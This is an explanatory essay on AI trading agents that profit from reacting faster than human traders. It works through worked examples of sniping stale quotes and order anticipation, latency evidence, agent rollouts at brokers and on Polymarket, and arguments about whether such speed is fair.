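# AI trading agents that profit from being faster than people: positions, evidence, law and limits

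## How a fast trader profits from a slower one

An AI trading agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to buy and sell, and sends the orders itself from the account of a person or firm (its principal). Such agents now trade alongside people on stock brokerages, crypto exchanges and prediction markets (exchanges for contracts on whether some event will happen). An agent can act on public news while a person is still reading it, and some of what agents earn comes from being faster.

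People disagree about whether a deployed agent should profit from being faster than other traders. Some see speed as an advantage like any other, while others think the profit is wasteful or unfair to the other side of the trade. Some would leave the matter to each exchange's rules, and others want the companies that build the agents to limit the practice themselves. One small trade is enough to show how the practice works, and following it takes only a few market terms.

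### The order book

Most electronic exchanges run on an order book, which is the list of standing offers to buy and sell something at stated prices. Take a prediction-market contract as the thing for sale. On Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, a contract on whether a crypto price will rise over a short window pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, as *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes. A price of $0.52 therefore amounts to roughly a 52% chance. An invented book for a contract of this kind might look like this:

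| Side | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | $0.56 | 300 |
| Offer to sell | $0.52 | 100 |
| Offer to buy | $0.50 | 200 |
| Offer to buy | $0.49 | 400 |

A maker posts a standing offer, and a taker accepts one. The spread is the gap between the best price at which a taker can buy and the best price at which a taker can sell. If those prices are $0.52 and $0.50, a taker who buys 100 contracts and sells them right away loses $2. Takers pay the spread to trade immediately, and makers hope to earn it for waiting.

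The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. The offer with the best price trades first, and among offers at the same price, the oldest trades first. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) calls this rule price-time priority. Arrival time therefore matters. Latency is the time between an event and the arrival of a trader's order at the market, including the time taken to notice the event, decide what to do and send the order. Some writers use the word only for the time spent sending, as in *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). That makes sense for firms whose machines notice and decide almost instantly, but for people and language models, noticing and deciding take up most of the time.

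### One trade in four seconds

Suppose the 100 contracts on offer at $0.52 belong to Ruth, who trades from a laptop. She thinks they are worth about $0.51 and is happy to sell for a cent more. Then an official announcement makes the event more likely, and anyone who reads it would now value the contract at $0.60. Ruth's offer has become a stale quote, meaning a standing offer whose price no longer reflects public information. She wants to cancel it, but she needs four seconds to read the headline, find her order and click. An agent needs 300 milliseconds, so its order reaches the exchange 3.7 seconds before her cancellation and buys all 100 contracts at $0.52.

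The agent has paid $52 for contracts worth $60. Ruth has $52 where, had she been in time, she would still hold contracts worth $60. Leaving fees aside, the trade has moved $8 from her to the agent's principal. For any quantity Q, stale price p and new value v, the transfer is

Q × (v − p) = 100 × ($0.60 − $0.52) = $8.

The $8 is an average, because the contract pays either $1 or nothing. Six times in ten the agent collects $100 and gains $48, and four times in ten it loses its $52. The average gain is therefore 0.6 × $48 − 0.4 × $52 = $8. Ruth may be better off for selling on a given day, but she would be worse off on average if she kept making sales like this one.

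Sniping is taking a stale quote before its owner can cancel it. It is the plainest form of latency arbitrage, which is profiting from public information by acting on it before others can react. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, describe latency arbitrage as an opportunity so mechanical and obvious that traders compete for it mainly on speed. Ruth's case fits this description because the announcement was public, it took no judgement to see which way the price should move, and she would have agreed with the agent about the price four seconds after two o'clock.

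She would also have lost if the news had been bad and the contract had fallen to $0.44, because nobody would have taken her offer and she would have been left with contracts worth less than before. Her offer is therefore more likely to be taken when the news is good, which is when she would rather not sell. A maker's loss from trading with someone who knows more or reacts sooner is called adverse selection.

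In heavily traded markets, four seconds is mostly too late. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) examined a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and the matching futures contract. Trading intensity rose tenfold in the quarter-second after an economic release, and prices started to move within a tenth of a second and finished within five seconds. A cancellation after four seconds would arrive when the price adjustment was nearly complete. A thinly traded prediction contract may well adjust more slowly, which would give Ruth a better chance of cancelling in time.

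A faster laptop would not fully protect her either. *To snipe or not to snipe, that is the question!* (2019) models a market where the maker is itself one of the fast firms, and the other fast firms still race to take its quote before it can withdraw. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so somebody comes first even when everyone saw the news at the same instant. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013), Budish, Cramton and Shim base their proposal to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions on this point.

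### The same trade with the facts changed

The agent can also profit from Ruth when there is no announcement. Suppose her offer stands at $0.52 all afternoon, while the agent spends an hour on polling data and the record of similar events and concludes that the contract is worth $0.60. If it is right and buys her 100 contracts, Ruth loses the same $8, and her account statement would look the same as after the sniping. But this profit comes from superior analysis, not speed. The agent could have waited another ten minutes and earned just as much, and Ruth could have cancelled at any time but had no reason to. Aquilina and colleagues distinguish the two cases by who can observe the information. Latency arbitrage exploits signals that everyone can see at once, whereas the classic models of trading concern private information that only some traders have. Here the agent reached a private conclusion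 from public data.

News traders who react quickly share markets with investors who patiently work out what a stock is worth. VU Amsterdam's *Fast trading crowds out investors, but improves the market* (2026) reports research by Albert Menkveld and Ion Lucas Saru that contrasts the two groups. Baldauf and Mollner (2020) point out in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* that faster rivals leave researchers less time to trade on a finding before others respond to it.

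Much of what language-model agents do probably falls between speed and analysis. Suppose the two o'clock news is a forty-page court ruling, which the agent digests in twenty seconds and a careful person in half an hour. Delaying the agent's order by five seconds would lose it nothing, but delaying it by half an hour would eliminate the profit. Whether the agent's advantage counts as speed or analysis depends on the length of the delay, and the answer can change as tools spread. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, Lopez-Lira and Tang found in 2023 that a model's reading of a headline predicted a stock's initial reaction on about 90% of portfolio-days. They also found that the returns from trading on it shrink as more traders use such models. Interpreting the ruling is profitable when only one trader can do it, but once every trader has a model that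 can, they compete on speed again.

The roles can also be reversed, with the agent offering the 100 contracts at $0.52. When the announcement comes out, the agent cancels its offer within 300 milliseconds. A person who reads the news and clicks "buy" four seconds later finds the offer gone and has to pay the new price or not trade. The agent has avoided an $8 loss, and the person has missed a gain that was available only if the agent was slow. The agent's result still depended on speed, because a five-second delay would have cost it the $8. An agent's results can therefore depend on speed even when none of the money comes from a slower person.

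Makers have strong reasons to want this defensive speed. *Optimal Market Making in the Presence of Latency* (2018) cites Hoffmann's 2014 finding that low latency lets makers revise stale quotes before others trade against them. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (Lehalle and Mounjid, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which a maker predicts the next price move from the balance of buying and selling interest. In that model, the prediction is less useful to a maker who lacks the time to cancel an order and post a new one.

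A fast trader can also profit when a slower one splits a large order across exchanges. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 300 contracts, and three exchanges each offer 100 at $0.52, with the next offers at $0.56. The fund sends three orders at the same moment, but the exchanges process them at different times because the lag before processing varies at random. *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* notes that traders therefore cannot synchronise orders across exchanges. When the first order fills, an agent watching that exchange guesses that more buying is coming. It buys the 100 contracts at $0.52 on each of the other two exchanges and offers them at $0.55, which the fund's remaining orders then pay. The fund has spent $6 more than it expected, and the agent has made $6 and holds no contracts.

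This is order anticipation: detecting that someone is trading and reaching the remaining offers before their order does. No news has come out, and the contract's value hasn't changed. The agent has profited from information about the fund's intentions, and the loser this time is a taker. If the agent guesses wrong, it owns 200 contracts that it can sell only at $0.50, and it is down $4. *A limit order book model for latency arbitrage* (2011) analyzes the general case and shows that when offers are spread evenly across prices, the fast trader does best by buying exactly as many contracts as the slow one is about to order.

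An institution that reveals the full size of its order too early will see prices move against it, and one that does nothing will not trade at all, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (Federal Register, 2010). Large buyers knew this problem long before electronic markets, when floor brokers handled it by feeding a large order through in pieces.

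Front-running can cause the fund the same loss without the agent needing to be fast. Suppose the agent works for the fund's broker and learns of the order before the market does, because the fund has entrusted it to the broker. The agent buys the 200 contracts on its own account first and resells them at $0.55, so the fund is again $6 worse off. Strictly speaking, front-running means trading ahead of an order known about through a position of trust. People also use the term for order anticipation, and sometimes for sniping, but the law uses it more narrowly.

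### Direct and indirect loss

Ruth lost money directly because a faster trader took her standing offer. Only makers can lose this way through sniping, but anyone who names a price and leaves the order standing overnight is a maker, including ordinary people who don't think of themselves as one.

The indirect loss reaches people who have never posted an offer. Picture a professional maker who quotes the same contract and also thinks it is worth $0.51. Whenever an ordinary buyer takes 100 contracts at $0.52, the maker earns $1. Whenever a fast trader takes 100 just after good news, the maker loses $8. With eight ordinary sales for every snipe the maker exactly breaks even, so $0.52 is the lowest price it can afford to ask. Write s for the maker's margin over fair value, J for the jump in value that news causes, and n for the number of ordinary sales per snipe. Breaking even then requires

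n × s = J − s, which gives s = J ÷ (n + 1).

With a jump of nine cents and n = 8, the maker needs a margin of one cent. If snipes come twice as often, n falls to 4 and the margin must rise to 1.8 cents. The maker now asks $0.528, so even a buyer who has never been sniped pays 80 cents more per hundred contracts. Over one round, four such buyers, each taking a hundred contracts, pay the maker $7.20 in margin, which covers the $7.20 the sniper takes from the maker.

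The arithmetic is crude, but fuller models follow the same basic logic. In *Optimal Market Making in the Presence of Latency*, whether a maker can profit depends on how the rate of small, uninformed orders compares with the rate at which the market trades through the maker's price. Better forecasting by other traders also widens spreads, because a maker loses $8 to a better forecaster just as it does to a faster trader, so speed doesn't explain the whole spread. Aquilina and colleagues treat sniping as a separate component from this older kind of adverse selection, and estimate that it makes up about a third of the effective spread in their London share data.

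In a theoretical model where fast and slow firms both post offers, a slow maker like Ruth breaks even although the fast firms snipe her in every race. A fast firm that posts an offer gives up its chance to snipe, so it wants a spread wide enough to compensate. That spread is also just wide enough to cover a slow maker's losses. If the model is right, takers ultimately bear the cost of sniping. But a slow maker breaks even only if she knows the odds and charges accordingly. If snipes make up one trade in five and Ruth still asks $0.52, she will lose money steadily.

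### How fast is fast

The fastest a person can react is about 200 milliseconds, according to *Speed Traders and Economic Announcements* (Niederhoffer, 2015), a post on a speculator's blog that takes the figure from an academic paper on algorithmic trading around economic news. Reading a headline and acting on it takes much longer. Small orders on the New York Stock Exchange took 10.1 seconds on average in January 2005, when the exchange offered only limited automated execution, and 0.7 seconds in October 2009, according to the Federal Register release. These times include the exchange's own handling, so they are only a rough guide to human speed. Ruth would take longer than four seconds if she were away from her desk or looking at the wrong screen.

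Language-model agents can take more than a second to make a trading decision. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, ran open models with 7 and 14 billion parameters through a simulated day of trading in Nvidia and Amazon shares, and the best-performing setups took between 386 and 1,302 milliseconds per decision. Compressing the larger model cut its decision time from 1,302 to 713 milliseconds and raised its return for the day from 17.2% to 26.5%. Speed did not make up for bad trading, since the smaller model lost 7.3% at 386 milliseconds. The simulator gives quicker agents better prices by design, so these results cannot show that real markets reward speed.

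More elaborate agents take far longer. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) recorded a median wait of 0.9 seconds before GPT-5 began to answer at its lowest reasoning setting, and about 22 seconds at its highest. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several model-driven roles debate each trade, at more than 240 seconds per decision in its quickest configuration. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed two live fleets. One acted about every five minutes, and the other acted on schedules of fifteen minutes to four hours, plus triggers that the agents set themselves. Ruth has ample time to cancel her order before agents this slow can trade against it.

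The 300 milliseconds in the example probably come from ordinary code, because an agent does not have to deliberate when the news breaks. Its model can decide in advance to buy at anything below $0.58 if a certain announcement comes, and a simple program can watch for it and place the order. According to Finance Magnates' *Will Human Traders Be First To React To News Events Ever Again?*, software that scans text for set phrases reads a news item in a couple of hundred milliseconds. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, advises keeping language-model reasoning off the time-critical path, largely for the sake of speed. Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, tested this division of labour in a real-time market simulator. Extra reasoning improved the agents' choice of which offers to accept, but it also led them to try to accept offers that had already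 expired. The agents became competitive with a fixed algorithm once the model handled only the judgement and prewritten code did the rest.

High-frequency trading firms are much faster than agents that rely on language models. In the most common kind of race that Aquilina and colleagues observed on the London Stock Exchange in 2015, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The hardware record in *Exstill* for turning market data into an outgoing order is 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Wang and Saxena use a slower figure for such firms, a ten-thousandth of a second, but the quickest model in the simulated share trading was still more than 3,800 times slower than that. An agent that leaves a standing offer where these firms trade, and relies on its language model to cancel it, is in much the same position as Ruth.

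## Where AI agents trade against people today

How often an agent trades with someone like Ruth depends largely on where its principal has an account, and the number of places that accept agents grew quickly in 2026. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that brokers first connected AI agents to their platforms only about six months before August. By then ThinkMarkets, IG Group, eToro and Robinhood all let customers connect agents. MetaQuotes and Spotware, which own most of the trading software that brokers get from outside suppliers, had also released their own connections for agents. Nine of the ten major brokers and platforms that allowed agents accepted Anthropic's Claude, so if Anthropic built a limit on trading into Claude, it could affect customers at nearly all of them. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that the crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit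 have also added features for trading through agents.

### Agents in retail accounts

Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, is the best documented case. On May 27 it began letting customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents use outside data and services. It confined each agent to a separate account, where the agent could spend only what the customer had deposited and, at first, trade only shares (Robinhood, 2026). The company warned that it does not supervise or audit these agents and that their strategies may be hard to stop in real time.

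In late September Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, for customers with no technical skill. The customer chooses an OpenAI or Anthropic model and gives it instructions in plain English (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The agent asks for approval before each trade unless the customer turns this setting off (Robinhood, 2026), and the setting affects speed more than the choice of model does. An agent that needs approval can't trade until the customer responds, so it would rarely have beaten Ruth to her offer.

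Customers have reasons to turn approval off. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which will repeat a standing instruction around the clock, and an overnight strategy is of little use if its trades have to wait until morning for approval. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks human review of each action is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. According to Adoni, the Bank is looking at kill switches and circuit breakers instead.

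Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, the news site The Information reported, and more than 150,000 by late September, or about one for every 190 customers. Robinhood said agents used its tools nearly 30 million times a day, which Roberts described as transactions. Many of those tools only supply market data, so probably only a small part of the roughly 200 daily uses per account are trades. Abhishek Fatehpuria, who manages Robinhood's brokerage products, told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research, while others were comparing an agent's results with their own or setting several agents against each other. ThinkMarkets has seen similar use, though its chief executive told Adoni that the volume of trades from agents was rising.

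Professional trading desks are more cautious. In a survey covered by *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026), nearly half of the firms use generative AI in production but give it little freedom to act alone. Human traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of relationships between people. The traders have an interest in that forecast, and Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto data company Nansen, has an interest in the opposite one. He told Ang that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028, but that the turning point had not yet come.

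The agents' results so far give the sceptics some support. In a live currency-trading test, the University of Hong Kong recorded returns ranging from a 9.9% gain for Alibaba's Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, and the models that traded more often did not reliably earn more. Adoni reports that in other public contests with real money, most models lost money and traded too much, and that models given the same instructions made very different decisions. A faster agent can still lose money to a person if it misreads the news.

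### Who fills a retail agent's order

If a Robinhood customer's agent reads good news and buys 100 shares of a large company, the seller is often not a person. Robinhood charges no commission on shares and earns money by sending customers' orders to trading firms and exchanges, which pay for them. The firms hope to earn part of the spread, and they do best when the customer's order gives no information about where the price is going, as The Information explains.

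In the earlier arithmetic, a maker earned $1 on each ordinary sale and lost $8 on each snipe. A trading firm that buys retail orders counts on most of them being like the $1 sales. If agents caused more of the $8 losses, the firm would pay Robinhood less for the orders and might also offer retail customers worse prices. The Information raises the possibility of lower payments, but also the possibility that agents might trade so predictably that firms would pay more. In July it was too early for the firms to tell.

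Either way, if a fast agent profited from trading a large company's shares, the first loss would fall on a firm with much faster machines. The agent would also struggle to make that profit, because prices in the S&P 500 fund mentioned earlier finished adjusting within five seconds of an economic release, and many agents take longer than that to decide. Wang and Saxena found that all fifteen of the academic trading agents they examined had to wait for a language model and for outside data, and that ten also had to wait while several agents conferred. None had a fast way to interrupt its deliberation when the market moved suddenly.

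### Why thinking costs speed

A language model reasons by writing out intermediate steps, which takes time. More reasoning can improve an agent's decision, but the offer it is considering may be gone before it finishes. Cheng and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and the Royal Bank of Canada, studied this trade-off by giving agents based on frontier models a task familiar to bank traders. The agent receives tenders, which are offers to trade a block of shares at a stated price. Each tender lapses if nobody accepts it in time. The agent must choose which to accept, then close out the resulting position while market prices keep changing.

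The experimenters varied how much the agents reasoned and how fast the simulated market moved. As described earlier, extra reasoning led the agents to make better choices but also to try to accept expired tenders. It also helped them carry out conditional trades, but more often left them with shares they had failed to sell. The balance of gains and losses depended on the speed of the market.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent gains $8 if it reads a piece of news correctly and trades on it, and loses $8 if it reads it wrongly. It is right 60% of the time after one second of reasoning, 75% after five seconds and 85% after twenty. Meanwhile other traders are taking or cancelling the stale offers, so that half of them are gone after h seconds, half of the rest after another h seconds, and so on. An agent that thinks for t seconds and is right with probability q then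 earns on average

2^(−t/h) × (2q − 1) × $8.

| Agent's method | Half of offers gone in 0.5 s | Half gone in 4 s | Half gone in 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for 1 second | $0.40 | $1.35 | $1.58 |
| Reasons for 5 seconds | under $0.01 | $1.68 | $3.78 |
| Reasons for 20 seconds | under $0.01 | $0.18 | $4.44 |
| Reasons beforehand, then acts in 0.3 seconds | $3.69 | $5.32 | $5.58 |

Among the agents that start reasoning when the news arrives, the quickest does best in the fastest market and the one that reasons longest does best in the slowest. The agent in the last row avoids this trade-off because it did its twenty seconds of reasoning before the news came and left a simple program to place the order. It keeps the 85% accuracy, which would earn $5.60 with no delay. Its 0.3-second delay reduces that by about a third in the fastest market and by very little in the two slower ones.

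Cheng and colleagues call work moved into ordinary code in this way "compiled". The extreme case is a fixed algorithm with no language model. Compiling most of the work let the agents catch up with that algorithm, but the study does not show that a model plus a program beats a good program alone.

Retail customers can already do something similar. One use Robinhood suggested at its May launch was to have an agent test a rule on past prices and then run it, buying shares that have fallen unusually far and selling when they recover. Once the rule is running, a model doesn't need to deliberate over each trade.

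This workaround is limited to events the agent can foresee. A program can wait for an inflation figure, a goal or a move in the bitcoin price because the agent knows in advance what form the news will take and what it will mean. The program can't do much with the forty-page court ruling, which has to be read first, so the last row of the table doesn't apply to that kind of news.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran language-model agents on live markets for US shares and Polymarket contracts, and found that delaying the agents' actions consistently worsened their results. The researchers analysed the agents' reasoning day by day, so the test mostly shows how decisions go out of date over longer periods and reveals little about races lasting seconds.

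### Automated accounts on Polymarket

Programs can take over much of a market when the news comes in a predictable form, as it does for Polymarket's short crypto contracts. The relevant news is the coin's price, which anyone can watch on the large exchanges. Near the end of a five-minute contract, a small move in bitcoin can change the contract's value by several cents, so a standing offer may become outdated several times in a minute.

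Polymarket launched fifteen-minute and one-hour contracts in September 2025 and five-minute contracts in early February 2026. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain data company Dune, found that these contracts made up 20–25% of all Polymarket volume by early 2026. Takers traded $2.3 billion of the five-minute contracts between February 15 and March 30, counting each contract as $1.

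Armani then sorted every taker's address by its behaviour between February 15 and March 15. An address counted as a heavy bot if it made at least 10,000 trades, on at least 20 days and across at least 20 hours of the day. It counted as an active bot if it made at least 1,000 trades, on at least 10 days. The automated share of volume is the two groups' combined share.

| Length of contract | Automated addresses | Occasional traders |
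|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 55% | 4–5% |
| 15 minutes | 62% | 4–5% |
| 1 hour | 45% | 26% |
| 4 hours to a week | 31% | 41% |

The right-hand column combines the groups Armani calls casual and regular, except in the hourly row, where it covers only casual traders. Most of the remainder belongs to "frequent" traders, who made at least 100 trades in the month. The five-minute contracts look slightly less automated than the fifteen-minute ones. Armani says this is because they were new, while bot owners had had months to tune their programs for the fifteen-minute contracts.

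The groups differ mostly in how often they trade. In the five-minute contracts, 6,189 automated addresses made 56 million trades, or about 9,000 each, while 43,898 casual addresses made 166,000, or fewer than four each. On the five- and fifteen-minute contracts, the bots averaged $6–7 a trade and the casual traders averaged $15–25.

These figures probably give the right broad picture, but they classify addresses by number of trades, which can mistake people for bots and bots for people. An address that trades 100 times a day for ten days counts as an active bot. A person could trade that often with one of the 231 outside apps registered with Polymarket, some of which place a bet with a single tap in a chat window, and Armani acknowledges that such trades look the same as automated ones. Conversely, a program that makes 900 trades a month counts as a frequent trader. Frequent traders account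 for 40% of five-minute volume, so if all of them were programs, the automated share would be about 95% instead of 55%.

The method also cannot distinguish a program that a language model wrote or steers from an ordinary trading script. Most of these bots may not involve AI agents in the sense used here, so the figures describe only the bot trading that an agent would be joining.

The most serious gap for Ruth's case is that Armani classified only takers, and Ruth is a maker. About 95 of every 100 contracts traded in the five-minute markets went to takers who were automated or traded very often, so someone who leaves an offer standing will almost certainly trade with one of them. The data don't show how many of the offers came from people like Ruth. If nearly all the makers are bots too, sniping in these markets is mostly bots taking money from other bots. People who tap "up" or "down" a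 few times are takers, and bots affect them mainly through the prices that automated makers charge.

### Where the other side is a person

An agent can snipe a person only if the person has left an offer standing and no faster machine has taken it first. In large listed shares, a faster machine usually has. Trading firms there win races by millionths of a second, and they would take a person's stale offer long before a language model had finished reading the headline that made it stale. An agent that trades these shares is therefore one of the slow traders.

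Short-term prediction contracts are the clearest example of a market where automated accounts trade alongside ordinary people and react much faster. But simple scripts would react faster than an agent that reasons about each trade, so the agent can profit from speed there only by writing a script to compete with them.

Agents that read and reason have the most room to profit in thinner markets, where fewer fast machines are trading and the news takes some interpretation. In Armani's data, occasional traders were already the largest group of takers in crypto contracts lasting four hours or more. That analysis doesn't cover contracts on elections, court cases or company decisions, where a model that reads the news in twenty seconds would have the greatest advantage over a person who takes half an hour. The makers in these contracts may well include more people, though these sources contain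 no count of them.

Similar conditions may soon exist for shares traded at unusual hours. Robinhood plans to let customers trade a selection of US shares at weekends from early 2027, if regulators agree. Suppose a company announces on a Saturday morning that it is being taken over, and somebody who has left an order to sell its shares is out for the day. An agent instructed to trade around the clock could take that order a minute later or an hour later, so making it wait five seconds would not protect the seller.

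## The case that speed is a legitimate edge

The agent that took Ruth's offer accepted a price she had set herself, as the exchange's rules allowed anyone to do, and it didn't lie to her or break a promise. People who defend profit from speed start there, and the strongest form of their argument has four premises. First, speed is only a means, and whether it is fair depends on how a trader uses it. Second, fast traders are useful because they bring prices into line with the facts. Third, people who lose to them accepted that risk when they chose to trade. Fourth, a trader who has paid to know things sooner has earned the profit. Anyone who accepts all four premises has little reason to want an agent to hold back.

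### Speed as a tool

In its 2010 concept release, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it is unfair for some traders to gain an advantage by investing in technology. Angel and McCabe (2010), of Georgetown University's business school, replied in *Fairness in Financial Markets* that speed is neither fair nor unfair in itself, and that most of what high-frequency traders do is old business done faster. Nathan Rothschild is supposed to have learned of the British victory at Waterloo by carrier pigeon, and a program that scans news feeds does much the same job. Some fast traders do cheat. For example, spoofers post orders to trick others into changing their prices and then cancel them, but that would be cheating at any speed.

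Angel and McCabe condemn a broker who buys ahead of a client's large order, but they defend a stranger who does the same after guessing from public trades that the order is under way. They judge such trades by where the trader got the information and whether the trader owed the buyer any loyalty.

To judge the ordinary uses of speed, they use seven dimensions of fairness from the finance scholars Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman. The right-hand column below shows the same list applied to the agent's purchase from Ruth.

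| Dimension | High-frequency trading, according to Angel and McCabe | The agent's purchase from Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from coercion | Fair, apart from manipulation that forces others to sell | Fair: she chose to post the offer |
| Freedom from misrepresentation | Fair | Fair: the agent told her nothing |
| Equal information | Disputed: machines beside the exchange get data slightly sooner | Fair: the announcement was public |
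| Equal processing power | Disputed: many investors cannot afford the computers | Unequal: 0.3 seconds against four |
| Freedom from impulse | Fair | Fair |
| Efficient prices | A question for evidence, favourable so far | The price was right 3.7 seconds sooner |
| Equal bargaining power | Fair | Fair: neither could dictate terms |

Defenders of high-frequency trading respond to the two disputed rows about information and computing power by arguing that anyone may rent space for a computer in the exchange's data centre at a published price, and that the head start is too small to matter to ordinary investors. Even an order sent from 3,000 miles away arrives only about a hundredth of a second late. The argument about open access holds better for AI agents than for trading firms, since Ruth could connect her own agent far more easily than she could rent a place in a data centre. The argument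 about small delays doesn't apply to AI agents, because Ruth's delay is 3.7 seconds and decides whether she keeps her contracts.

Angel and McCabe also separate procedural fairness, meaning that the same rules apply to everyone, from fairness of outcome. High-frequency trading easily passes the procedural test. On outcomes, they observe that people tolerate a lot of inequality in markets, where some investors can hire better analysts and Warren Buffett has more skill than most. They also cite a stricter standard, from a study of fairness in the property market, under which nobody should gain simply by imposing an equal loss on someone else. They conclude that most high-frequency strategies harm nobody, but their account of news trading omits the person who sells at the old price. Ruth's $8 loss and the principal's $8 gain clearly breach the stricter standard.

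A defender can fairly say that this standard is too broad. Under it, the agent that spent an hour on polling data before buying from Ruth would also be in the wrong, and so would the winner of nearly every trade between two speculators in a contract that pays a fixed dollar. Still, if the trade only moves money from one side to the other, defenders of speed need to show some benefit to other people.

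### Hayek's arbitrageur

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of that benefit in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and that prices pass on a summary of it. If a new use for tin turns up or a source of supply disappears, the price rises and users everywhere economise without needing to know which happened. For this to work, somebody who does know has to act. Hayek therefore regarded the arbitrageur, who profits from differences between local prices, as doing useful work. He also complained that people treated gaining an advantage from better communication or transport as almost dishonest.

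Hayek's arbitrageur knows something that others don't. An agent that buys on good news resembles him but lacks that advantage, since the two o'clock announcement was on Ruth's screen as well. She would have cancelled her offer 3.7 seconds later, and new offers would then have appeared at around $0.60 without anyone trading at the old price, so the agent only made the price change sooner.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ordinary customers trade sixty contracts a minute in this market. Fewer than four change hands during a 3.7-second head start. If each trades eight cents away from its value, the errors add up to about 30 cents, compared with the $8 that the snipe transferred. The forty-page court ruling gives the agent a lead of nearly half an hour. If the price would otherwise have stayed eight cents wrong all that time, nearly 1,800 contracts would have traded at a wrong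 price, with errors totaling more than $140. Hayek's argument has real force when the agent leads by half an hour but very little when it leads by seconds, because a manufacturer who uses prices to plan next month's purchases gains nothing from a price that is right four seconds sooner.

Defenders reply that fast trading should be judged by its effect on the whole market, not on one trade. Angel and McCabe describe a share that one investor will buy for no more than $10.00 and another will sell for no less than $10.10. A market maker then offers to buy at $10.04 and sell at $10.06, so the next seller and the next buyer each do four cents better. Makers can quote prices this close together only if they can change them quickly. This is a good defence of the agent that cancels its own offer in 300 milliseconds. It is a weaker defence of the agent that takes Ruth's offer, because snipers are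 one reason makers need to be fast. Only measurement can settle whether fast trading narrows spreads on balance.

One defense of speed is that it keeps related prices in line. If a fund that holds the S&P 500 shares trades at $100.00 while the shares inside it cost $99.90, ordinary buyers of the fund overpay by ten cents until an arbitrageur sells the fund and buys the shares. Competition among arbitrageurs keeps such gaps small. That justifies having arbitrageurs, but it doesn't justify rewarding the one who wins by a few millionths of a second, since the runner-up would have closed the gap just as well.

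The argument that fast agents make prices more accurate is stronger in thin markets. If someone leaves an order to sell shares and goes out on the Saturday a takeover is announced, that order could hold the price at the wrong level all day, and an agent may be the only trader around to correct it. However, the markets where a fast agent improves accuracy most are also the ones where it is most likely to be trading against someone who isn't watching.

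*Ethics for Automated Financial Markets* (Cooper, Davis and colleagues, 2020) goes further and treats the market's effectiveness as the ethical goal of automated trading. Cooper, Davis and colleagues argue that trading algorithms will evolve to promote this goal if regulators don't interfere too much, and that they largely do so already. On this view, Ruth's loss counts against the agent only if it makes the market work worse, for instance by driving market makers away. Anyone who thinks her loss matters in itself will also want to know whether she agreed to the risk.

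### What a maker agrees to

Nobody made Ruth post an offer, and she accepted an exchange whose rules favour whoever arrives first. In *Rational Bargaining Theory and Contract*, the legal scholar Randy Barnett (1992) sets out a test of consent that he devised for contracts but that is useful here too. Under this test, people who stay silent about a background rule consent to it if they could easily have learned of it and easily have agreed on something else. Otherwise, they consent only to rules that match the common-sense expectations of people like them.

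A firm that quotes prices professionally easily passes this test. Ruth can protect herself too, though not with her limit price, which is only the worst price she will accept. The agent bought at exactly that price. She could ask for a higher price, as the professional maker did to cover its losses to snipers. If she knew an announcement was due at two, she could set her offer to expire at 1:59, although this wouldn't work for a court ruling that might come at any hour. She could run software that cancels her offers when news breaks. Or she could sell at once for $0.50 and give up $2 on her hundred contracts.

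Whether a person can avoid a loss also matters in law. Angel and McCabe quote the definition of "unfair" in the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The definition covers only consumer financial products, and even there a single $8 loss would hardly be a substantial injury, though the same loss every week might be.

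Ruth can take these precautions only if she knows she needs them. Suppose she is new to the market and doesn't know that agents are watching it. Her screen doesn't show which orders come from programs. She has agreed that the first order wins, but she probably doesn't realise how often hers will come second after news, and whether it makes sense to post an offer depends on those odds.

Ruth also can't agree to different terms, because an exchange doesn't let her post an offer that only people may take. Barnett makes a related point about clauses that fix the damages for breaking a contract. If courts won't enforce such clauses, we can infer little about what two parties wanted from the fact that they didn't write one. Similarly, we can infer little about what Ruth wanted from her failure to exclude agents.

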